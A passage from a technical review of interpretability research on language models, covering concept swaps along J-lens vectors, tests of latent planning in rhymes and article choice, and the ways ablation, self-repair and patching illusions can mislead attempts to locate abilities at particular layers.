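Suppose the vector for *spider* is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the vector for *ant* is (1, 0, 0), and h is (1, 1, 2). Then h contains 1.25 of *spider* and 0.25 of *ant*. Swapping these amounts changes h to (1.4, 0.2, 2). The third number stays the same because both J-lens vectors have 0 in that position.

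The researchers applied this swap at every token position of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. They repeated the test on their 50 two-hop questions, each time swapping in a random concept from the same category as the true intermediate concept. The answer that fits the new concept became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage would rarely produce that particular answer, so these rates are strong evidence that the models use the intermediate concept.

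Swapping *spider* for *ant* could also change the answer directly, without any later layer retrieving the number of legs, if the J-lens vector for *spider* includes a little of *eight*. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This gap is about four of the 25 layers they sampled, which is too large to come from coarse sampling.

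The result shows that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs. It is weaker evidence of where either step happens, because a swap can succeed at any depth between the layer that writes a concept and the last layer that reads it.

Another experiment bears on the worry that removing a J-lens vector leaves most of a concept in place. For each intermediate concept, the researchers built a second direction without using the lens, a difference of averages based on prompts that imply the concept through different clues. The part of this direction in the J-space typically explained only 10–15% of its variance. They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop prompts:

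| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the answer that fits the target |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the second direction | 61% |
| Remainder of the second direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

The last row shows that later layers were using the remainder to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevented that, the effect nearly disappeared. On two-hop questions, the large part of a concept that a J-space ablation leaves behind therefore seems to have little effect by itself, although it can help later layers restore what the ablation removed.

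### One swap and several questions

If many parts of the model use the same J-lens vector, one swap should change the answers to different questions consistently. When the researchers swapped *France* for *China* across a band of middle layers, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tested four kinds of question in each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

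The swap did not affect some tasks, even though they depended on the same information. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question and swapped *Spanish* for *French* at the question's tokens. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages. *Spanish* appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the lens readings alone would not have shown which tasks depended on the swapped representation.

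Line length gave a similar result. While the model continued a passage and broke its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model had to state a line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the number's first letter, the swap changed F to S. The model must have tracked the length in all three cases, but an experiment that only removed J-lens vectors during ordinary writing would have missed this.

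### The order of results in a calculation

The J-lens can also show several intermediate results of one calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which has the intermediate results 21 and 42, and it correctly answered 49. None of these three numbers appeared in the lens in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in the ranking together, and at about 71% of depth they separated in the order of the calculation. The number 21 reached first place, 42 followed about 8% of depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

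These readings come from the last token position, so the model carried out the successive steps there without writing them out. They agree with the component ablations on Llama-3-8B, which also located the calculation at the last position, after attention had moved the numbers there.

The researchers then ran activation patching to check whether the model uses these values. Patching affected the calculation at the same depths where the lens showed each result, which supports the order of the steps. But patching usually copies a whole vector, so a successful patch doesn't show that later layers read the number 21 along its J-lens vector in particular.

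Number-word swaps made up 48 of the 192 trials on different questions about the same item, and they worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or that it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the J-lens vectors for the number tokens.

The failed swaps don't show which explanation is right, because the intervention was probably too weak in either case. The researchers found that swaps tend to fail when the source concept's J-lens vector is only weakly active, and number words were the least active category. This may be because the formula changes the activation by the difference between the two concepts' coordinates. In the spider example, the coordinates were 1.25 and 0.25, so the swap moved a full unit from one concept to the other. If *three* had a coordinate of 0.30 and *five* had 0.25, the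 swap would move only 0.05, and the answer would probably stay the same even if the model were using the vector.

In the line-length experiment, swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers changed the length the model reported. But those were two-digit numbers that the model had to report, and it may handle small number words differently. Until someone finds the directions in which the model represents small number words, removing their J-lens vectors is not a reliable test of where it calculates with them.

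### Directions for the structure of a solution

Besides intermediate results, a model may need to keep track of which earlier steps each step in a written solution depends on. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent this structure and removed them. They described the structure using two quantities, depth and distance. The depth of a step is its level in the chain of dependencies, not its depth in the network, and the distance between two steps is the number of links separating them. If a solution works out the cost of apples, then the cost of pears, and then the total, the total is one level deeper than the two costs.

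They first developed the method on small tree diagrams, where the model had to list the nodes on the shortest path from one node to another. They reduced the model's vectors to their ten main directions of variation, its principal components, and fitted two linear probes. One finds a single direction that predicts depth. The other finds a projection B, usually onto five dimensions, such that

‖Bxᵢ − Bxⱼ‖ ≈ distance between nodes i and j

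where xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's vectors for the two nodes. The experimenters then removed the directions they had found at a chosen layer, using joint removal.

For GSM8K, Dawes and colleagues used 400 solutions from each of two 14-billion-parameter models: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen, and the chat model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on. The researchers then had the models retry, under ablation, the problems they had originally got right. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

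| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The ablations had only a small effect on the reasoning model. It solved 364 of the 400 problems (91%) before ablation, about 20 fewer after the distance ablation, and about 10 fewer after the random one. Removing both kinds of direction did less harm than removing distance alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

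The chat model's losses are too large to be noise. Dawes and colleagues take them as a sign that the part of its processing that depends on these directions is more fragile and more concentrated, not that the model represents structure more strongly. They note that its solutions were shorter, it was less accurate from the start, and random removal also hurt it more. The comparison can't show what training for reasoning changes, because it uses two different models rather than one model before and after such training.

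The random control is also too lenient to show that structure is what matters. The probes were restricted to the ten main components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers on the tree task, so removing directions from that small set changes a typical vector far more than removing random directions does. Dawes and colleagues also tried a stricter control on the tree task, removing the main components of the model's vectors over its written reasoning. This lowered accuracy about as much as removing the structural directions did.

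A further test used questions about the common ancestor of nodes in a tree. The reasoning model kept 52% of its originally correct answers when the experimenters removed the structural directions, compared with 73% when they removed random ones. But removing the structural directions also corrected about a third of the wrong answers, so overall accuracy stayed at 40%. On GSM8K, the experimenters retested only problems that the models had solved, which could not reveal such corrections, so the reported losses may exaggerate the net damage.

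The probes recovered the structure of the tree task most accurately in the middle to late layers, but this doesn't show which layers use it. The experimenters also chose the intervention layers by performance, without checking the choice on separate data. The GSM8K results are therefore tentative evidence that the chat model depends on something in these directions, and weak evidence about the layers where this happens.

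### Choosing a later word first

Here, a model plans if it chooses a later word in advance and this choice shapes the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent *Austin*, and this representation may cause it to write *Austin* later. This is not planning, because the model would write *is* next in any case.

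Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a rhyming couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed *fight*, and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When they replaced *fight* with *light*, the ending became "the morning light". The change from *coming* to *morning* matters because it came before the rhyme.

The example fits both conditions but may have a simpler explanation. *Morning* and *light* often occur together, so the swapped vector may have promoted *morning* directly, without the model selecting a word to lead up to its rhyme. The swap also acted at every token position, so it doesn't show when or where the model selected *light*.

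*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), a study of two much smaller models, appeared to show that such methods can't even detect planning. Jacopin tried six interventions to change Gemma 2 2B's rhymes, and none produced the target word. One of them, contrastive steering, adds the difference between the vectors from two kinds of prompt. It worked for recall, where adding the difference between the vectors for France and Germany changed *Paris* to *Berlin* with a probability of 39%. For rhymes, it succeeded less than 0.5% of the time in each of the 20 groups tested.

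Intervening on the features of a cross-layer transcoder did work. This is a separate network that represents the output of the MLP blocks as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for a different word. In one poem, this raised the probability of *around* from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt. Jacopin concluded that recall uses directions in the residual stream and that planning uses something else.

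The comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the successful method also had easier conditions. Jacopin groups the six failed interventions together as residual-stream methods, but four of them also added transcoder features. None of the six suppressed the natural rhyme, and each counted as a success only if the target became the model's top prediction. The successful method did suppress the natural rhyme, and Jacopin scored it by how much the target's probability rose. That probability reached 10% in only 9 of 136 cases, and the median was about seven in a billion, so nearly all of these cases would have failed under the stricter rule.

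Claude's couplet is also evidence against the conclusion, because the coordinate swap acts on directions in the residual stream. The swap removes *fight* as it adds *light*, which the six failed methods did not do. Jacopin also cites work by Maar and colleagues that used contrastive steering to change models' rhymes, and now limits the claim to the six methods tested.

Jacopin's successful intervention may have nothing to do with planning. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could redirect a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku by intervening at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. In a corrected version of July 2026, Jacopin states that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in the small models. It works only at the final token of the prompt, where the rhyme is the next word and the model has no words left to write before it.

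Jacopin also skipped groups of layers in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. The intact model rhymed in only 2 of 10 couplets. With layers 22 to 25 skipped, it rhymed in none, a drop that could easily be chance. But with only layers 24 and 25 skipped, it rhymed in 8, so layers 22 and 23 (85–88% of depth) seem to matter for rhyming when the last two are missing. A rhyme doesn't show that the model planned ahead, since it can find one when it reaches the end of the line.

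### Why large models might plan and small ones not

Hanna and Ameisen used the same methods to compare five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task required planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write *an* if it is going to say *accountant*. The two smallest models always chose *a*. Performance improved with size across the next two, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose *an* in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

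The experimenters identified transcoder features that represent the planned word, such as *accountant*, and set them to zero. This made the models worse at choosing *an* but hardly affected cases that required *a*, the more common article. The plan seems to matter only when the planned word requires an article other than the model's default, so testing the ablation mostly on nouns that take *a* would not have revealed its effect. Multiplying the features by five improved the choice of *an*, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got it wrong. Boosting random features did not help.

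They also tested the simpler explanation that the features for *accountant* promote *an* directly. When they held all other features fixed, so that the planned word could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker. The planned word must therefore work largely through later features that select the article. The swap from *fight* to *light* would need a similar check.

Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so they do carry a rhyme forward. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these changes suited the new rhyme by removing the last word from both the original and the altered second line, then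 steering the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both. The altered words had not made the new rhyme more likely, so there was little sign of backward planning.

The features active when Qwen-3 writes a rhyming couplet suggest that it writes most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it attends to the end of the first line and retrieves the sound that the last word has to match. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also had features for a specific upcoming word, which it can use to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

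| Model | Task | Do earlier words adapt to the later one? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Couplet | Yes, in the example of *fight* and *light* |
| Qwen-3 14B | Choice of *a* or *an* | Yes |
| Qwen-3 14B | Couplets | Little sign of it |
| Gemma 2 2B | Last line of a poem | No effect from the line break |

The best evidence that model size matters comes from the Qwen-3 family, because the tasks and methods stayed the same while the ability grew. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also links the formation of a planning site, a place that holds planning information during processing, to particular model sizes and architectures. Jacopin suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters, but this is based on comparing two models that also differ in training data and design.

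Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same 14-billion-parameter model plans ahead when choosing between *a* and *an* but not when writing a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn the kinds of planning that are common in their training text and improve their predictions most. The choice between *a* and *an* comes up constantly, while composing a line to fit its last word is rare.

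The choice of test may also exaggerate Claude's lead over Qwen-3. The evidence of backward planning in Claude is one example in which an earlier word changed in a fitting way. Earlier words also changed in Qwen-3, and only the further test showed that they did not help with the rhyme. Claude might pass that test, but one example isn't enough to tell.

Training is another possible cause. In ordinary pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts *a* before *accountant* still receives the correct *an* from the text, so failing to plan has little consequence. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output, where the model has to continue from any unsuitable early word it writes.

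## From lost performance to location: what can go wrong

Researchers map abilities to depths in a model in two steps. If ablating a component harms a task, they infer that the model needs that component for the task, and from this that the model performs the task at that component's depth. For example, Llama 3.1-8B gets sums wrong without layer 15, so they infer that it needs layer 15 for arithmetic, and then that it does arithmetic there.

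Performance can drop after X is ablated even if X doesn't carry out the task itself. The drop may come from whatever the experimenter put in X's place. X may also be needed only to deliver inputs, as when it passes numbers to another layer that adds them. Performance can also stay the same even if X normally plays a part, because later components may make up for its loss.

### Damage done by the replacement value

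Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need, while spoofing adds false information. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model depends on the component. Suppose a head writes information that identifies the Colosseum, and resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a sentence about the Louvre. The model loses the evidence for the Colosseum and also gains evidence for the Louvre. The replacement can also clash with the rest of the vector and produce a combination that never occurred in training, so that later layers behave erratically.

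Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by searching for the least harmful constant to replace a component's output. Li and Janson start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent. They tested the method on each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small separately, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is *John*. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements contains information about the prompt, so most of the harm under the usual methods must come from spoofing.

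The methods also rank the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal constants, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zeroing. A map based on zeroing may therefore identify the wrong components as most important, as well as exaggerate their importance.

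Zeroing can even strengthen the signal it is supposed to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe any replacement value v for a neuron as a dose of the signal that the neuron normally carries:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's value on the prompt, a′ is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at a, a dose of 0 sets it to m, which removes the difference in its value between the two prompts, and a dose of −1 sets it to a′.

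Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, and later layers treat higher values as evidence of truth. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, would remove that evidence. Setting it to 0 would give both statements twice the evidence of falsehood that the false statement normally has, because 0 is twice as far below the midpoint as 1 is. Zeroing this neuron would therefore make the model worse on true statements and more confident on false ones, and neither change measures the effect of losing the signal.

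Mean ablation does better on average, but not for every prompt. If two matching prompts have nearly the same value, a′ − a is small, so even a slight distance from their midpoint amounts to a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of the standard methods, and that it differs from prompt to prompt.

### Two maps of factual recall from one model

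Li and Janson also showed how much the replacement value can change a depth map. They ran causal tracing, the test that Choe and colleagues used, on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. In this test, the experimenter damages the subject of a sentence, restores part of the network, and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns.

Researchers usually add random noise to the subject's vectors. Li and Janson instead replaced the vectors with a trained constant, which contains no information about the subject. They trained the constant on 60% of their prompts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

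| Attention layers restored at the last token | Recovery after noise | Recovery after the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best group of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15 to 23, on average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The noise-based map shows small contributions from most of the network. The constant-based map shows contributions concentrated in a few places, and the best group is layers 30 to 34 (65–73% of depth). Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% of the lost probability, far more than any other attention layer. The constant-based map also agrees with earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who used a different method and found most of the heads that link a subject to its answer in layers 24 to 45 of the same model.

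A sharper map isn't always more accurate. Li and Janson trained the constant so that the restored component would recover as much of the answer as possible, which favours high peaks. The low values are more convincing, because layers 15 to 23 recovered almost nothing even with a constant trained to maximise recovery. The 7% in the noise-based map therefore probably came from traces of the subject that the noise had left behind.

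### Damage that later components hide

Even a harmless replacement can give a misleading result if other components respond to it. Suppose head A adds 3 logits to the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. A later block C reduces the lead of whichever answer is ahead, in this case by 1 logit. Head B could support the right answer but normally adds nothing. The table shows what happens when an experimenter removes A.

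| Contribution to the lead | Intact model | A removed, no response | A removed, B and C respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block C | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total lead | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If B and C didn't respond to the ablation of A, the model would give the wrong answer. Their response, called self-repair, keeps the answer right, so accuracy doesn't change. The lead falls by only 1, a third of what A contributed.

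*The Hydra Effect* reports both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, tested on 1,209 prompts that require a fact. In one example, when researchers ablated the attention block of layer 18, the attention block of layer 20 increased its support for the model's original answer. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

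Self-repair can change the shape of a depth map as well as lower its values, because it doesn't hide the same share of the damage at every layer. The last layers have few layers after them to make up for their loss, so ablation reveals more of what they contribute and could make them look more important than middle layers that do just as much. Early layers raise a different problem, because later layers depend on their output. Ablating them in Chinchilla therefore did a lot of harm, although they added almost nothing directly to the answer's score.

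The amount of self-repair also varies with the size of the model, at least on one task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on prompts like the one about Mary and John. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the resulting harm, H, into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the reduction in other heads' normal suppression of the leading name. B is the net change in what all remaining components contribute, and N is the effect of the final normalization. In the example above, D is 3, R and B are 1, and N is 0, so H is 1.

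Zeroing ten heads removes different amounts from different models, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablation until D was about 0.8 logits in each. They then repeated the test with the suppressing heads and the main backup heads fixed at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation.

| Model | Contribution removed | Harm with normal responses | Harm with responses blocked |
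|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the right name's lead grew slightly, so ordinary ablation would have made the heads seem useless. Blocking the responses exposed most of the damage. In the three largest models, more than half of the damage reached the output. The smaller models have more suppression to release. The suppressing heads reduced the lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Backup heads still respond in the larger models, but their net contribution is small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses may partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

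A small and a large model can therefore have similar scores after an ablation even when the amount of damage is very different. The evidence comes from sentences with a fixed template, so it doesn't show how well larger models recover from losing arithmetic or planning components.

### Why models appear to repair themselves

Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, although its name suggests that some components stay idle until another one fails. Researchers once suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so teaches it to cope with their absence. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout.

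Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, which is that the components respond to the signal in the same way whether or not anyone ablates it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose λ of these neurons and measured how much various later neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict. If E is the contribution, the proposed rule is

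E = own + γλ

where *own* and γ are constants for each later component. A component that switches on only after damage would break this rule, because its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

Head B and block C from the earlier example both fit the rule with a γ of −1. With an *own* of 0, C contributes −1 at the normal dose and 0 when the signal is gone. With an *own* of 1, B contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 when the signal is gone. B's contribution follows one straight line as the dose changes, even though B looks like a spare part that switches on when the signal is lost.

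Of the 81 directions that Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between. This is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task. But they chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and they tested only one kind of question with a one-word answer, so other components may respond differently on other tasks. On the name-retrieval task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be affected followed the rule.

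If the explanation holds more widely, the amount of self-repair depends on the replacement value, because each value changes the activations by a different amount. Zero ablation and mean ablation of the same head could then trigger different amounts of compensation in later layers, which would account for part of the difference between their maps.

### Needed for a task but not computing it

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out spoofing and knows that the model needs a component. The component may compute the answer, store a fact in its weights, relay information between positions or enable other components to work. Ablating it could cause the same loss in every case.

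| Role | Example | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Late MLP blocks that produce the result of a sum in GPT-J | Patching has little effect if the numbers change but the result stays the same |
| Relaying | Attention that moves the numbers in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B | Patching still has an effect when only the result stays the same |
| Storing | MLP blocks that add facts about a name | Ablation harms those facts but not the processing of other names |
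| Enabling | Attention to the first token of a prompt | Ablation harms many unrelated tasks |

Comparing replacement values can also help identify components that play an enabling role. If zeroing a component's output greatly reduces performance but replacing it with its average barely does, later layers probably need something from that component that stays much the same across prompts.

A component may also be necessary because it removes something. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the average was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. This happened mainly in the first two thirds of the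 network. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern.

The researchers also removed one layer's contribution from the input of the next layer. The next layer then tended to add back some of what was missing, especially early in the network. This could be one reason why removing a layer reduces performance so little, though Patrawala and colleagues caution that such an input never occurs in normal use and that the response may have a different cause.

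They suggest that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes those that don't fit. At "202" in the number 1,808,202, for example, one layer might add *hundred*, *thousand* and *million*, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, skipping a layer leaves the previous layer's wrong candidates in the residual stream, which could make a calculation fail even though the skipped layer did no arithmetic.

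This possibility matters for the map of Llama 3.1-8B because the model's two critical layers for mathematics, 15 and 18, lie in the part of the network where corrections are common, and numbers are among the tokens with the most corrections. One test would be to skip layers 14 and 15 together. If uncorrected output from layer 14 causes the arithmetic errors, skipping both layers could do less harm than skipping layer 15 alone.

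### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

No one knows the full mechanism of a large language model, so researchers can't check an ablation map against the truth. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on a chip whose mechanism is known, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled the transistors in a simulation of the chip one at a time, and each time checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

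Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Some transistors were needed to start only one of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, but on an ablation map they would look like Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

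The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it would be a mistake to define a transistor's function by the game that fails without it. Likewise, a layer whose removal lowers a model's GSM8K score may perform an operation that mathematics problems need and trivia questions don't, even if that operation isn't specific to mathematics.

A correct location may also explain very little. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a fable, describes a researcher who collects computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems all have a damaged video card. The card is necessary for the display, but the finding doesn't explain how the computer works.

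### Whether a fact can best be changed where it is stored

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J knew. They used causal tracing to estimate how much each MLP layer contributed to recalling each fact. They then used ROME, which edits one weight matrix in one MLP block, to make the model give a false answer, trying the edit at each of nine layers.

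The tracing results did not predict where the edits would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

The test was less strict than these figures suggest. ROME worked so well at every layer except the last, with an average score above 96%, that there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average across all conditions, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The lack of a connection therefore can't be due only to ROME's high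 success rate.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one of them can override what the others add. Causal tracing shows where the intact model carries the information, which may not be where an edit can change the output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at that layer, and a failed one would not show that the map was wrong. The experiments used short English prompts and two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so tracing results and editing success might be more closely related in other models or for other kinds of knowledge.

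### What a double dissociation adds

Suppose disabling layer 16 lowers accuracy on sums by 40 points and accuracy on factual questions by 5. Layer 16 may matter more for sums, or sums may be easier to disrupt. If disabling layer 9 lowers accuracy on factual questions by 40 points and accuracy on sums by 5, a difference in how easily the tasks are disrupted can't explain both results, because each task lost far more accuracy than the other in one of the two experiments. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence than a large loss on one task.

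It shows that the two tasks don't depend on the same components to the same degree, but not what those components do. Layer 16 could relay numbers and layer 9 names, while all the calculation and retrieval happened elsewhere. The tasks may also differ in the length or format of their answers, so that one ablation harms the model's ability to write out an answer and the other its ability to choose one from a list.

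Double dissociations can occur even within a single mechanism. For example, two programs might share a binary adder. The first adds only numbers whose sum is less than 8, and the second adds only multiples of 8. Breaking the circuit for the lowest binary digit makes the first program fail on odd numbers and leaves the second unaffected. Breaking the circuit for the eights digit impairs the second program and leaves the first unaffected. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though both programs use the same adder for the same operation.

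The transistors that stopped only one game could lead to the same mistake. If disabling one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and disabling another does the opposite, the results form a double dissociation, even though the chip has no module for either game. Similarly, two layers of a language model could each look specific to one kind of arithmetic problem because the two kinds use different parts of a shared mechanism.

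The result would be stronger evidence for where a capability is located if it held across several versions of each task. If disabling layer 16 harmed sums written in digits, in words and as stories, but spared factual questions with equally short answers, the explanation would have to involve something all the sums share. Llama-3-8B needs extra exchanges of information between tokens for sums in stories and programs, so a dissociation shown only for plain sums might not hold for those.

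### A direction that works but that the model doesn't use

Removing or patching a direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change a model's answer as the experimenter hoped, even though the model never uses that direction to represent the concept. They call this an interpretability illusion.

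The illusion requires two directions at right angles. The activation along the first, the disconnected direction, differs between the prompts but has no effect downstream. The activation along the second, the dormant direction, could change the answer but is the same on both prompts. If an experimenter patches along a direction halfway between the two, the difference along the disconnected direction activates the dormant one.

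Suppose a component's output consists of two numbers. The first has no effect on later layers, and a high value of the second makes *Paris* a more likely answer than *Rome*. The output is (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−2, 0) for the Colosseum. The direction halfway between the two axes is v = (0.71, 0.71). The Eiffel Tower's projection on v is 1.41 and the Colosseum's is −1.41, so patching adds 2.83v, or (2, 2), to the Colosseum's vector.

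| Operation on the Colosseum's vector | Result | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Patching along v from the Eiffel Tower | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Projection ablation of v | (−1, 1) | 1 |

The intact model can't have used this component to tell the two landmarks apart, because the only number that later layers read was 0 for both. Patching still makes the model favour *Paris*, which makes v seem to represent the landmark. Projection ablation has the same problem. It is supposed to remove information, but in this example it changes the value along the dormant direction from 0 to 1.

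One check is to remove the part of v that later layers don't use and patch along what remains. Here only the second axis remains, and both landmarks have the value 0 on it, so the patch has no effect and the illusion disappears.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example of this illusion in one of the model's MLP blocks on the name-retrieval task. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the answer when patched, and the one they found seemed to encode the position of a name. Earlier analysis had shown that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. Such a search is especially likely to find illusions because it selects for any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model normally uses it. The risk is greatest inside MLP blocks, which have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the matrix that follows the neurons maps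 many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to illusions, and they also found a direction there for the same information that passed further tests.

They also link the illusion to model editing. A ROME edit has nearly the same effect as patching one direction, so it can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

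Zhengxuan Wu and others dispute this claim in a published reply, which Ahmad and colleagues cite. Makelov and colleagues also offer another interpretation of the same mathematics: the component may contain two directions that both carry the concept but whose effects on the output normally cancel. Patching only one would then reveal a real representation that has no overall effect. They find this unlikely, because almost every MLP block between two components that exchange information would have to contain such a pair. Under either interpretation, a successful patch doesn't show that the component contributes to the answer in the intact model.

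The J-lens is less prone to this problem than a search for effective patches, because Gurnee and colleagues calculated its vectors from average effects on unrelated text and intervened in the residual stream. But a large average effect shows only that a direction can change the output, and a dormant direction can do that too. The better evidence is that swapping the part of a concept outside the J-space had little effect when they held the J-space part at its normal value.

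### Checks that make a location more credible

A matched control should change the residual stream by the same amount as the targeted ablation, at the same layers and token positions. The controls in the tests of Claude's descriptions of experience did this.

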